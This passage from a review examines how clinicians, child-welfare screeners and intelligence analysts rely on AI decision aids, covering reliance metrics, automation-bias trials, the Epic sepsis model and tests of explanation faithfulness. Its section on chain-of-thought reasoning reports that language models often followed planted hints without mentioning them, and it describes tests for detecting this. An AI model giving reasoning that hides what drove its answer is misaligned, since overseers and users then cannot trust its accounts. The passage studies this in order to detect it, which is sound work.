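During two days of observation, teams spent five to ten minutes on each case. They spent most of this time reviewing the details and only a minute or two on the final discussion. Teams weighed facts that made abuse more likely, such as an adult's criminal record, against facts that made it less likely, such as a trusted adult in the child's life. The short time per case limits how long any explanation can be, since one that took three minutes to read would use at least 30% of that time.

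The researchers then observed a simulated session in which three teams reviewed real past cases with a risk score from 1 to 20. They looked for problems such as lack of trust, difficulty resolving disagreements with the model, and concern about reducing a complex case to one number. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, but screeners have to decide whether to investigate now. A family may need a visit even if removal is unlikely, so a low score and a team's decision to investigate may both be correct.

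Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays and tested them with 12 non-experts and 13 experts. They suggest that the most useful display for screeners lists how much each fact about a case raised or lowered its score. This closely resembles how they had seen screeners weigh facts before introducing the model.

The list can also be faithful, because the county's model is a form of linear regression, which adds up weighted facts. A fact with weight *b*, value *x* and average value *m* moves the total by *b*(*x* − *m*) compared with an average case. The model has 461 possible inputs, far too many for a screener to follow in a few minutes, but software can calculate each contribution exactly. A similar list for a deep neural network might not be faithful, so the screeners' experience supports this style of display, but not with every model.

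### What public-sector developers report

Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people in five countries in late 2016. They worked on projects in areas including child protection, policing, tax and prisons. Most were modellers or project managers, so the interviews show mainly how organisations tried to win users' trust, and only indirectly what users thought.

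Staff at two tax agencies said they could build neural networks but often chose other models because colleagues accepted a system more readily when someone could explain it. Many of the systems in use were logistic regressions or random forests. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, and the one behind the HIV tool had at least 500. Few users could follow that many trees, so colleagues may have accepted these systems because they heard a good general explanation, not because they could inspect the model.

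A police contractor started with 18,000 variables and reduced them to eight. The contractor had first agreed with the police on a target accuracy of about 75%, to make clear how much performance the simpler model had to keep. Agreeing on a target first is useful because the client decides how much error is acceptable before seeing which model the developer prefers.

One modeller in a justice ministry warned that when staff combine a model with professional judgment, they may use it only when it matches their intuition. If they always do this, the model never changes a decision, and the ministry gets no benefit from its accuracy, even if staff say they trust it and find it useful.

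Some resistance had little to do with opacity. The former head of a national predictive policing project said motorcycle police liked following a model's directions, which led them from one arrest to the next. Helicopter pilots disliked being told where to fly because they were used to deciding for themselves. Better explanations of the predictions might not have changed either group's attitude.

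Other organisations deliberately hid details from users. A tax analyst withheld the reasons for individual risk scores to keep auditors from investigating those reasons instead of following the model's overall output. Auditors' findings also become data for future models, so a change in what they look for can affect later predictions. In one police department, a tip-off led officers to investigate car washes for human trafficking. The department's model then learned to predict trafficking at car washes, largely because officers had looked there.

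Veale points out that most fears about staff manipulating models were precautionary rather than based on experience. In a later case, nurses did change their notes for CONCERN, although they were trying to make the system more accurate. Hiding how a model works might prevent such changes, but it would also make it harder for auditors or nurses to notice when the model had missed something.

### Comparing reasons across occupations

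The same five reasons appear in several occupations, but they don't always mean the same thing.

| Reason | Clinicians | Public-service staff | Intelligence analysts and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fit with their own reasoning** | Compare predictions with their own impression of the patient (Wu and colleagues; Schwartz and colleagues; Kelly and colleagues) | May use outputs only when they match intuition, according to a modeller (Veale) | Compare outputs with what they already know, as the officer on the aircraft carrier did |
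| **Ability to check** | Examine the patient or read the records (Rahman and colleagues; Schwartz and colleagues) | Review the details of the case as a team (Zytek and colleagues) | Look for independent sources |
| **Past errors** | Some tolerate occasional errors (Schwartz and colleagues); others fear that false alarms will make staff ignore alerts (Rahman and colleagues) | Little direct evidence from users | Errors appear in several accounts of lost trust |
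| **Workload** | Avoid tools that need extra clicks (Darla and colleagues) | Have five to ten minutes for each case (Zytek and colleagues) | Object to tools that require them to write out every step |
| **Who is blamed** | Prescribers worry about liability (Wu and colleagues) | A tax agency may have to defend a decision at a tribunal (Veale) | Staff may have to tell their bosses that a tool's answer was wrong |

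Fit with one's own reasoning appears in all three columns, and it should worry a deployment team more than any other reason because it leads people to reject outputs that would have corrected them and accept outputs that repeat their mistakes. A team that finds high trust should ask how often staff changed their minds because of the model, and whether the changes were improvements.

The ability to check outputs probably differs between occupations. Clinicians may learn within hours whether a warning was right. Screeners usually learn much less about their mistakes, because the county investigates only the cases they select. If they dismiss a report about a child who is being abused, they may never find out unless someone makes another report. Like the analysts who wait months for a correct answer, they have little chance to learn from experience how much to trust the outputs. They need feedback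 from outside their daily work, such as a review of a random sample of dismissed cases.

### Differences that may come from the method

Past errors are prominent in the intelligence studies partly because Dorton and Harper asked participants to recall an event that had changed their trust. The Australian, Danish and HIV clinicians were reacting to prototypes and had no past errors to recall, so not mentioning any doesn't show that clinicians are more forgiving than analysts.

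Whether a tool was already in use may also explain differences within medicine. Six of the 14 Australian participants asked for information about how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. The clinicians who used CONCERN didn't ask for accuracy figures until the interviewer raised the subject. Both groups were hospital doctors and nurses, so occupation probably doesn't explain the difference. Clinicians may think about what a good tool should include when they examine a prototype, but use whatever information they have when they are seeing patients.

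Studies can also reach similar findings because of their methods. Rahman and colleagues adapted many of their questions from Schwartz and colleagues, so it is less surprising that both found accuracy, understanding and agreement with clinicians' judgment to be important. Kelly and colleagues describe a "trust journey" from understanding the model to assessing its risks and deciding whether to rely on it. Their interviews followed much the same order, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the result.

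Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because everyone answered similar questions about the same tool. The difference between prescribers and support staff at the HIV clinic is therefore better evidence than any difference between HIV clinicians and tax officials. The same applies to the difference between nurses and doctors in CONCERN. Only nurses worried about whether their record-keeping suited the model. Doctors had less reason to worry because the model didn't use their notes.

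Researchers could test the apparent difference between clinicians and analysts by using Dorton and Stanley's critical-incident script with clinicians who have worked with an alert system for at least a year. If these clinicians also describe single errors that destroyed their trust, the apparent tolerance of clinicians in earlier studies probably came from the questions asked or from how briefly they had used the tools. If they still tolerate occasional errors, the ability to examine the patient becomes a more convincing explanation.

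## Comparing what users say with what they do

Researchers can test reliance directly by showing users outputs known to be right or wrong and recording what they do with each one. The results often differ from what the same people say about their reliance.

Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found this in two experiments with staff from US intelligence agencies. In one, imagery analysts counted four-door sedans in blurry satellite photos, and in the other, business analysts and editors counted mistakes in short texts. All participants also saw a count that supposedly came from an AI. Some saw only that count, while others also saw a table of statistics for six models and had to pick the model that fitted best.

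In both experiments, people who saw only the answer reported relying on the AI more. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 3.72 against 3.35 in the first experiment, a borderline result, and 3.90 against 3.30 in the second. But the display made no significant difference to how close people's answers were to the AI's. Hood also let half of the people in the second experiment choose their display. They reported relying on the AI much more than people without a choice did (4.12 against 3.08), but they didn't follow it significantly more closely.

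Two limitations weaken this contrast. Only one of the four statements behind the reliance score was about the participant's own behaviour. The other three were about whether the AI was reliable or worth using, so the score partly measures opinion. Only 28 of the 62 people without a choice finished the second experiment, compared with 55 of the 62 who had one, so those who remained may have been unusually patient. Even so, a manager with only the questionnaire would have concluded that offering a choice makes people rely more on AI, which the participants' recorded answers don't support.

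### Why accounts and conduct differ

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students worked on diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the AI as less influential than either of these groups did. The students apparently noticed that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them. If this is also true of analysts, interviews are a reasonable way to learn whether a model changed their minds, but a poor way to learn whether it improved their decisions.

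People also give answers they think are acceptable. If the rules require analysts to open the full report behind every flag, an analyst who doesn't has a reason to claim they do. The direction of this bias depends on the workplace. Staff may exaggerate their trust in a model that their director has championed, or exaggerate their doubts about it if they work in a profession where independent judgment is a point of pride.

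Under time pressure, people may rely on a tool they doubt. An analyst with ten minutes to finish a briefing, for example, may have no time to read the report behind the model's summary, and using the summary may seem better than leaving the subject out. This analyst can truthfully say "I don't trust it" even though the log records them accepting nearly every summary. A test without a deadline would miss this, so researchers should run at least part of the test under the time pressure of a busy day.

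### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Three of the simplest ways to measure reliance from a record of decisions are agreement, switching and weight of advice.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | Share of all final decisions that match the model's output | How often people and the model end up with the same answer | Whether the model influenced anyone |
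| **Switching** | Share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer | How often the model changes people's minds | Whether the changes were improvements |
| **Weight of advice** | For numerical answers, how far the person moves towards the model's answer | How strongly the model influences an estimate | Whether the person moved closer to the truth |

The formula for weight of advice is:

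weight of advice = |final answer − initial answer| / |model's answer − initial answer|

Suppose an analyst estimates that a convoy has 40 trucks, the model says 60, and the analyst settles on 55. The estimate rose by 15 out of a gap of 20, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the convoy really has 42 trucks, the advice made the estimate much worse, but the weight is still 0.75. A group average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because everyone may have moved halfway, or half the group may have copied the model while the other half ignored it.

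To measure switching or weight of advice, researchers need an initial answer from each person before they see the model's output. Hood's experiments didn't collect one, so they measured only how close the final answers were to the AI's. An analyst who counted 12 cars independently would look just like one who copied the number 12. Most researchers now avoid this problem. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used a procedure with more than one step, usually starting with an initial answer. But this changes the task, because an analyst at work usually sees the flag before forming any opinion. Someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it, so the procedure may underestimate everyday over-reliance.

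None of the three measures shows whether reliance was appropriate, because none compares decisions with the correct answers. Raees and Papangelis therefore separate them from measures that do, such as over-reliance and under-reliance. They also describe a stricter pair of measures that Schemmer and others introduced in 2023:

- Of the cases in which the person was initially wrong and the model was right, how often did the person switch?
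- Of the cases in which the person was initially right and the model was wrong, how often did the person stay with their answer?

These rates do not count agreement with a model in people's favor when they would have been right anyway, but they also leave out every case in which the person and the model made the same mistake from the start. Clinicians often take agreement as a sign of accuracy, so a team should count those shared mistakes separately.

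All of these measures work best when each output is either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that text from generative AI often has no single correct version. An analyst might keep two sentences of a summary and delete a third, without accepting or rejecting the whole. The team could treat each factual claim as a separate output, but it would then need a correct answer for every claim.

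### An exercise with 200 cases

Suppose ten analysts at the invented agency each judge 20 old reports with the model's help, and the agency knows the correct answers. Of the 200 cases, the model is right in 160 and wrong in 40.

| | Analysts accept | Analysts reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right (160)** | 136 | 24 |
| **Model is wrong (40)** | 18 | 22 |

The analysts reject 24 of the model's 160 correct outputs, an under-reliance rate of 15%, and accept 18 of its 40 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 45%. If they correct every wrong output they reject, the final decision is right in 136 + 22 = 158 of the 200 cases, or 79%, compared with 80% for the model alone. A one-point difference means little in 200 cases, but the analysts aren't adding the safety that the director may expect from human review.

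The combined result assumes that analysts correct every error they reject. This holds when the model gives a yes-or-no answer, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. But if the model names a ship, an analyst could reject the wrong name and choose another wrong one. If analysts corrected only half of the 22 errors they rejected, the combined result would fall to 147 correct cases, or 73.5%.

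Suppose the analysts also rate their trust in the model from 1 to 7, and the average is 5. Two very different groups of five analysts could produce this average, even though it sounds like moderate, healthy trust. Each group judged 80 right outputs and 20 wrong ones.

| | Trust rating | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five trusting analysts** | 7 | 0 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 84 of 100 |
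| **Five sceptical analysts** | 3 | 24 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 of 100 |

Nobody in the exercise has a trust level of 5, and the two groups have opposite problems. Training everyone to be more cautious would help the trusting analysts catch errors but might lead the sceptics to reject even more correct outputs. The trusting group makes more correct decisions only because the model is usually right. If a false report could lead an official to accuse the wrong country, the agency might still prefer the sceptics, who accept 2 wrong outputs compared with the trusting group's 16.

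The director also needs to know how often analysts are right without the model, which their initial answers would show. If they would have been right in 65% of cases, the model helps them considerably, even though they do not improve on its accuracy, but if they would have been right in 85%, it makes them less accurate.

The 45% is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 wrong outputs. Its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 60%, and should be wider still because each analyst judged several of those outputs. A team that mainly wants to measure over-reliance needs to include many errors. The combined accuracy of 79% then depends partly on how many errors the researchers chose to include, so the director shouldn't treat it as a forecast for daily work.

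### When the advice is wrong

Recent trials have deliberately given professionals bad advice from language models. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes during the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

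Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations were flawed in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole unadjusted gap came from the three flawed cases, where it would have been about 23 points.

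Training physicians and letting them choose whether to use the AI evidently didn't prevent over-reliance. But the trial compared an assistant that makes errors with an error-free one, which no hospital can buy. Because every physician had access to AI, the trial can't show whether those given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a trial of a possible remedy with 72 physicians. All of them received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

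This is encouraging, but planted errors may be unusually easy to detect with other models. The researchers inserted them into one model's advice, so the other three were unlikely to make them too. A naturally occurring error may come from a gap in the training data shared by all four models. The traffic light could then be green for a wrong answer, and physicians might trust that answer more than they would with no light. A hospital could check this by collecting a model's real errors and recording the colour each one gets.

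An older experiment shows how strongly advice can sway people who cannot avoid seeing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. An agency that relies on its senior analysts to catch a model's errors would still miss many if they behaved like the very experienced radiologists.

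### Explanations and acceptance

Many users ask for explanations, but experiments suggest that explanations often make users more willing to accept both good and bad outputs.

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars. Participants received recommendations from real models, and they followed wrong ones even on tasks that people usually did correctly without help. Information about a model's training data, design, performance or individual prediction made them follow both right and wrong recommendations more often. They followed some wrong recommendations even when the information showed that the model was unsure.

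Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten. Most of the studies asked clinicians about their trust or confidence, so even a consistent increase wouldn't have shown that clinicians made better decisions.

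Two of the reviewed studies show that stated trust can make explanations seem more or less useful than they are. Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 practitioners who used decision aids and were considering chemotherapy prescriptions. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify wrong ones, a failure that a trust questionnaire could have made look like a success. Gaube and colleagues asked 223 physicians to review X-rays with advice. Marks on the image showing the reason for the advice made physicians without specialist radiology training more accurate but didn't meaningfully change their confidence in their diagnoses, so a confidence rating would have missed the benefit.

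*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) reported experiments in which people's ratings of trust and preference didn't predict how well they made decisions with the AI.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with explanations that could have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines wasn't statistically significant.

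Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which might be more useful than marks on an image, but there is little evidence on this so far. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier research mostly neglected how such explanations influence physicians' decisions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from a model, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. However, the 95% interval for the odds ratio, a measure of the effect's size, ran from about 7 to nearly 7,000, so the experiment can't rule out that the reasoning helped somewhat.

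The same physicians tended to give the biased responses neutral or negative ratings. They may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing the right diagnosis. If so, their ratings contained useful information that their answers didn't, and it would be a mistake to discard what users say whenever it conflicts with what they do.

### Whether laboratory results apply at work

Critics can reasonably object that people behave differently when their decisions have consequences. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Trials with physicians are closer to real work, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A physician working from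 a written case can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague.

Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when a correct answer was worth the effort of checking. A study participant who loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer may therefore check less than an analyst whose name will be on the report.

Field evidence also gives some grounds for optimism. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made their risk tool display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could use the county's records and what the caller had told them, while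 participants in many experiments see little besides the case and the advice.

But real work can also make over-reliance worse. Errors are often rarer at work than in an experiment, so people may be less suspicious of each output. Work also brings fatigue, interruptions and deadlines. Laboratory results may therefore overestimate or underestimate over-reliance.

Laboratory rates are more useful for comparing displays, or for finding which kinds of error people miss, than for predicting how many errors will go unnoticed at work. The invented agency can get a more realistic estimate by testing its own analysts on old reports, with their usual archive and deadlines. It shouldn't plant errors in live work, because an official might act on one.

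### Interviewing people after the test

A behavioural test shows that analysts accepted 18 wrong outputs, but not why. In an earlier study, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also review, Naiseh and colleagues observed and interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists as they used recommendations that came with explanations. Some skipped the explanations because they found them slow, complicated or redundant. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. These findings suggest why explanations didn't help practitioners spot wrong advice in the team's later study. A hospital that knew only the test result might have made the explanations longer, giving people another reason to skip them.

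After the 200-case exercise, the agency's researchers could ask each analyst to estimate how many of the 20 outputs they accepted. If an analyst says "about half" but the log shows 19, the researchers have found a habit the analyst is unaware of. They can then review several cases with the analyst, using the same mix of accepted and rejected outputs as in the interviews about the trial's logs.

Suppose the interviews show that in 12 of the 18 accepted errors, the analyst recognised the source and didn't open the report. In the other six, the analyst read the whole report, but the model's mistake matched what they already believed. The test counts all 18 the same way, but making reports quicker to open could prevent only some of the first 12.

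Interviews can also reveal that the test is wrong. Suppose that nine of the 24 right outputs the analysts rejected were flags on reports that repeated news they had already passed on. The agency's answer key marks those reports as important, but the analysts had no use for them. If the researchers count these nine flags as wrong outputs, the number of right outputs the analysts rejected falls from 24 to 15.

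| | Original answer key | Revised answer key |
|---|---|---|
| **Model alone is right** | 160 (80%) | 151 (75.5%) |
| **Right outputs rejected** | 24 of 160 (15%) | 15 of 151 (10%) |
| **Wrong outputs accepted** | 18 of 40 (45%) | 18 of 49 (37%) |
| **Analysts and model together are right** | 158 (79%) | 167 (83.5%) |

The analysts now appear to improve on the model by eight points instead of adding nothing. But the researchers can't accept this result yet, because they have changed the answer key only where it helps the analysts. Some of the 136 outputs that were scored as correct and that analysts accepted may have been flags on old news, which would make them examples of over-reliance. Someone who hasn't seen the analysts' decisions should apply the revised rule to all 200 cases before anyone recalculates the rates.

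## What user accounts cannot show about a model's reliability and interpretability

The agency could score its 200-case exercise because it had an answer key. In daily work, analysts judge the model by the outputs they see and can check. They can learn a lot about false alarms this way, but much less about missed reports and rare errors.

### Missed reports

Analysts who open the 80 flagged reports each day will soon notice that only about 16 matter, so they can estimate the model's precision (20%). But they don't see the 4 important reports among the 920 unflagged ones, so they have no way to estimate its recall (80%).

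Suppose 56 reports mattered each day instead of 20, and the model still flagged the same 16. Recall would be 29%, but the analysts' screens would look the same. An analyst who calls the model "thorough" is therefore guessing. Analysts sometimes hear about a missed report from a colleague or an angry official, but they can't tell how many others went unnoticed.

To measure recall, somebody has to read unflagged reports. Suppose the agency has people read 100 random ones a day for 23 days, and 10 of those 2,300 reports turn out to matter. That suggests the model misses (10 / 2,300) × 920 = 4 a day, which gives a recall of 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%. With only ten misses, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 89%. The agency should mix these reports with flagged ones and hide the flags, because people who expect to find nothing may read carelessly.

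### Rare errors

Suppose 14 analysts each review 50 different outputs, and one output in 1,000 contains a serious error. The chance that none of the 700 outputs contains one is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. If the analysts recognise only half of the serious errors, the chance that they report none rises to 0.9995⁷⁰⁰, or about 70%. Yet at the same error rate, a model producing 80 outputs a day would make about 20 serious errors in a year of 250 working days.

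Finding no errors in 700 outputs does put a limit on the error rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)⁷⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.43%

Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same answer. A rate of 0.43% would mean about 85 serious errors a year, so finding no serious errors in a sample offers limited reassurance. The agency would need about 3,000 outputs without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

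This calculation assumes that the outputs are a random sample and that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 0.86%. If all 14 analysts review the same 50 outputs, the bound is 5.8%, however strongly they agree that the model is reliable. But a single well-documented error proves that the model can make it, so interviews are much better at revealing that a failure exists than at showing that it doesn't.

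### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the medical software company Epic Systems to warn staff about possible cases. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. They described this as the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

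Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, for a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

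Clinicians in such a hospital could easily have complained about false alarms. They would have had more trouble noticing missed patients, because no alert appears for them. Correct alerts could also have led clinicians to overrate the model. It identified 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. Staff may have found the alerts for the other 660 convincing, but those alerts probably added little.

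In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the two results to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Singh says this definition has little clinical value, but that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

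This case shows that wide adoption is poor evidence of reliability. It is not evidence about deep learning, because the first version was a logistic regression, a fairly simple type of model. That version was opaque to clinicians mainly because it was proprietary.

### New versions and new sites

Even accurate knowledge of a model can go out of date when the model changes. In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trains this version on local data and uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis. A nurse who had learned over several years when to ignore the first version would have had to learn this again for the second.

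*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But when the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was only 13% to 26%.

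The threshold ranged from 14 points at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. If both hospitals used these thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A clinician who moved from one hospital to the other would have a misleading sense of what a score means there.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

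### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Users can say whether an explanation is clear or useful, but not whether it is faithful to how the model produced its output. Researchers can test faithfulness on the model itself, without participants.

One test of an explanation method is to randomise the model's weights. Suppose the agency's method is meant to highlight the words that led the model to flag a report. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the model has learned, and run the method again. If it highlights nearly the same words, the highlights don't depend on what the model learned. The method may just highlight names and unusual words, which would look sensible to an analyst in both cases. But a method can pass this test and still be wrong, since an unfaithful explanation may also change when the weights do.

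Researchers can also remove the inputs that the explanation lists as important. Suppose the model gives a report a score of 0.90, and the explanation lists "rifles", "port" and "Tuesday". Without those words the score drops to 0.35, while removing three random words leaves it at 0.87. This supports the explanation, but a report with missing words is unlike the training data, so the score may fall only because the text is unusual. It is safer to replace the words with plausible alternatives, such as "blankets" for "rifles", and repeat the test on many reports.

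The clearest test of an explanation method uses a planted shortcut. Researchers add a meaningless tag, such as "REF-7", to most of the important reports in the training data and train a copy of the model on that data. They then add the tag to unimportant reports. If the copy flags them, it has learned to use the tag, and a faithful explanation should list it. An explanation that instead lists a plausible word, such as "shipment", has failed. A method that passes may still miss subtler patterns in the real model, such as a combination of date, source and writing style.

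### When two explanation methods disagree

Two methods can explain the same output differently even if both describe the model correctly. Suppose a simplified model adds 0.6 to a report's score if it contains "weapons", "rifles" or both, and 0.2 if it contains "port". A report with all three words scores 0.8.

The removal method measures how much the score falls when one word is removed. Removing either "weapons" or "rifles" alone changes nothing because the other word is still there. The other method, Shapley values, adds the words one at a time and averages each word's effect over every possible order. "Weapons" adds 0.6 if it comes before "rifles" and nothing if it comes after, so its average is 0.3.

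| Word | Removal method | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| weapons | 0 | 0.3 |
| rifles | 0 | 0.3 |
| port | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One method ranks "port" as the most important word, and the other ranks it as the least important. Both rankings are correct, because the removal method shows which single word would have changed the score if removed, while Shapley values divide the score among all the words. An analyst who sees only one of the lists, under the heading "Why this report was flagged", can't tell that the other exists. Clinicians in the Australian intensive care study didn't mind such conflicts when the alert was right, but their tolerance doesn't show which list to use.

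The agency should therefore choose a method based on how analysts will use the explanation. If they want to know whether one doubtful word could have caused the flag, removing the word tests this directly, while Shapley values could mislead them.

### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it can leave out something that affected the result. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe earlier tests in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. The agency could run a similar test by adding "the minister has asked about this" to unimportant reports, then checking whether a language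 model flags them and whether its reasoning mentions the minister.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four other tests:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning.
- Insert mistakes into the reasoning.
- Rephrase it without changing its meaning.
- Replace it with meaningless filler.

If researchers insert mistakes or filler into a model's reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it. But a model that uses the meaning of its reasoning should give the same answer when researchers only rephrase that reasoning.

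Du and colleagues measure how much each step matters. They stop the model partway through a solution, let it finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the difference it makes to that probability:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is the next step, *V* is the probability before the step and *Q* is the probability after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two remarks looked equally important. The first had no effect. The second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

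When other language models were asked to pick out the steps that mattered, they did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. A model may also do much of its reasoning before it writes any text. When the smallest model used its extended "thinking" mode, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to end in the right answer from the first step onwards. These were small models working on mathematics, so the figures may not apply to larger models or to intelligence reports.

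People don't seem to be good at telling which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about how two models had solved simple arithmetic problems. Each question asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked sentence. Only one had, meaning that the model wrote something different when the researchers removed it. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and people who took longer or had more experience with AI did no better.

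Agreement between participants did little to show that they were right. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. A team could likewise be wrong to treat consensus among analysts as proof that they understand a model's reasoning.

But the experiment uses an unusual standard for influence. In one example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing it changed the next thing the model wrote, though perhaps not its final answer. Participants may reasonably have been looking for the sentence that supplied the information. The result shows that people can't reconstruct how the text developed, but it is weaker evidence that they would misjudge why the model reached its conclusion.

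Some evidence also supports written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although that study tested only one kind of hint. Du and colleagues cite research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation may therefore be more informative than a few sentences justifying an easy judgment.

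Researchers are trying to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal states, as in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026). This requires access to those states, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Without it, analysts can still check whether each claim in the reasoning is true and whether the conclusion follows. Neither check requires them to believe that the model actually reasoned that way.

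### Whether clinical AI needs explanations

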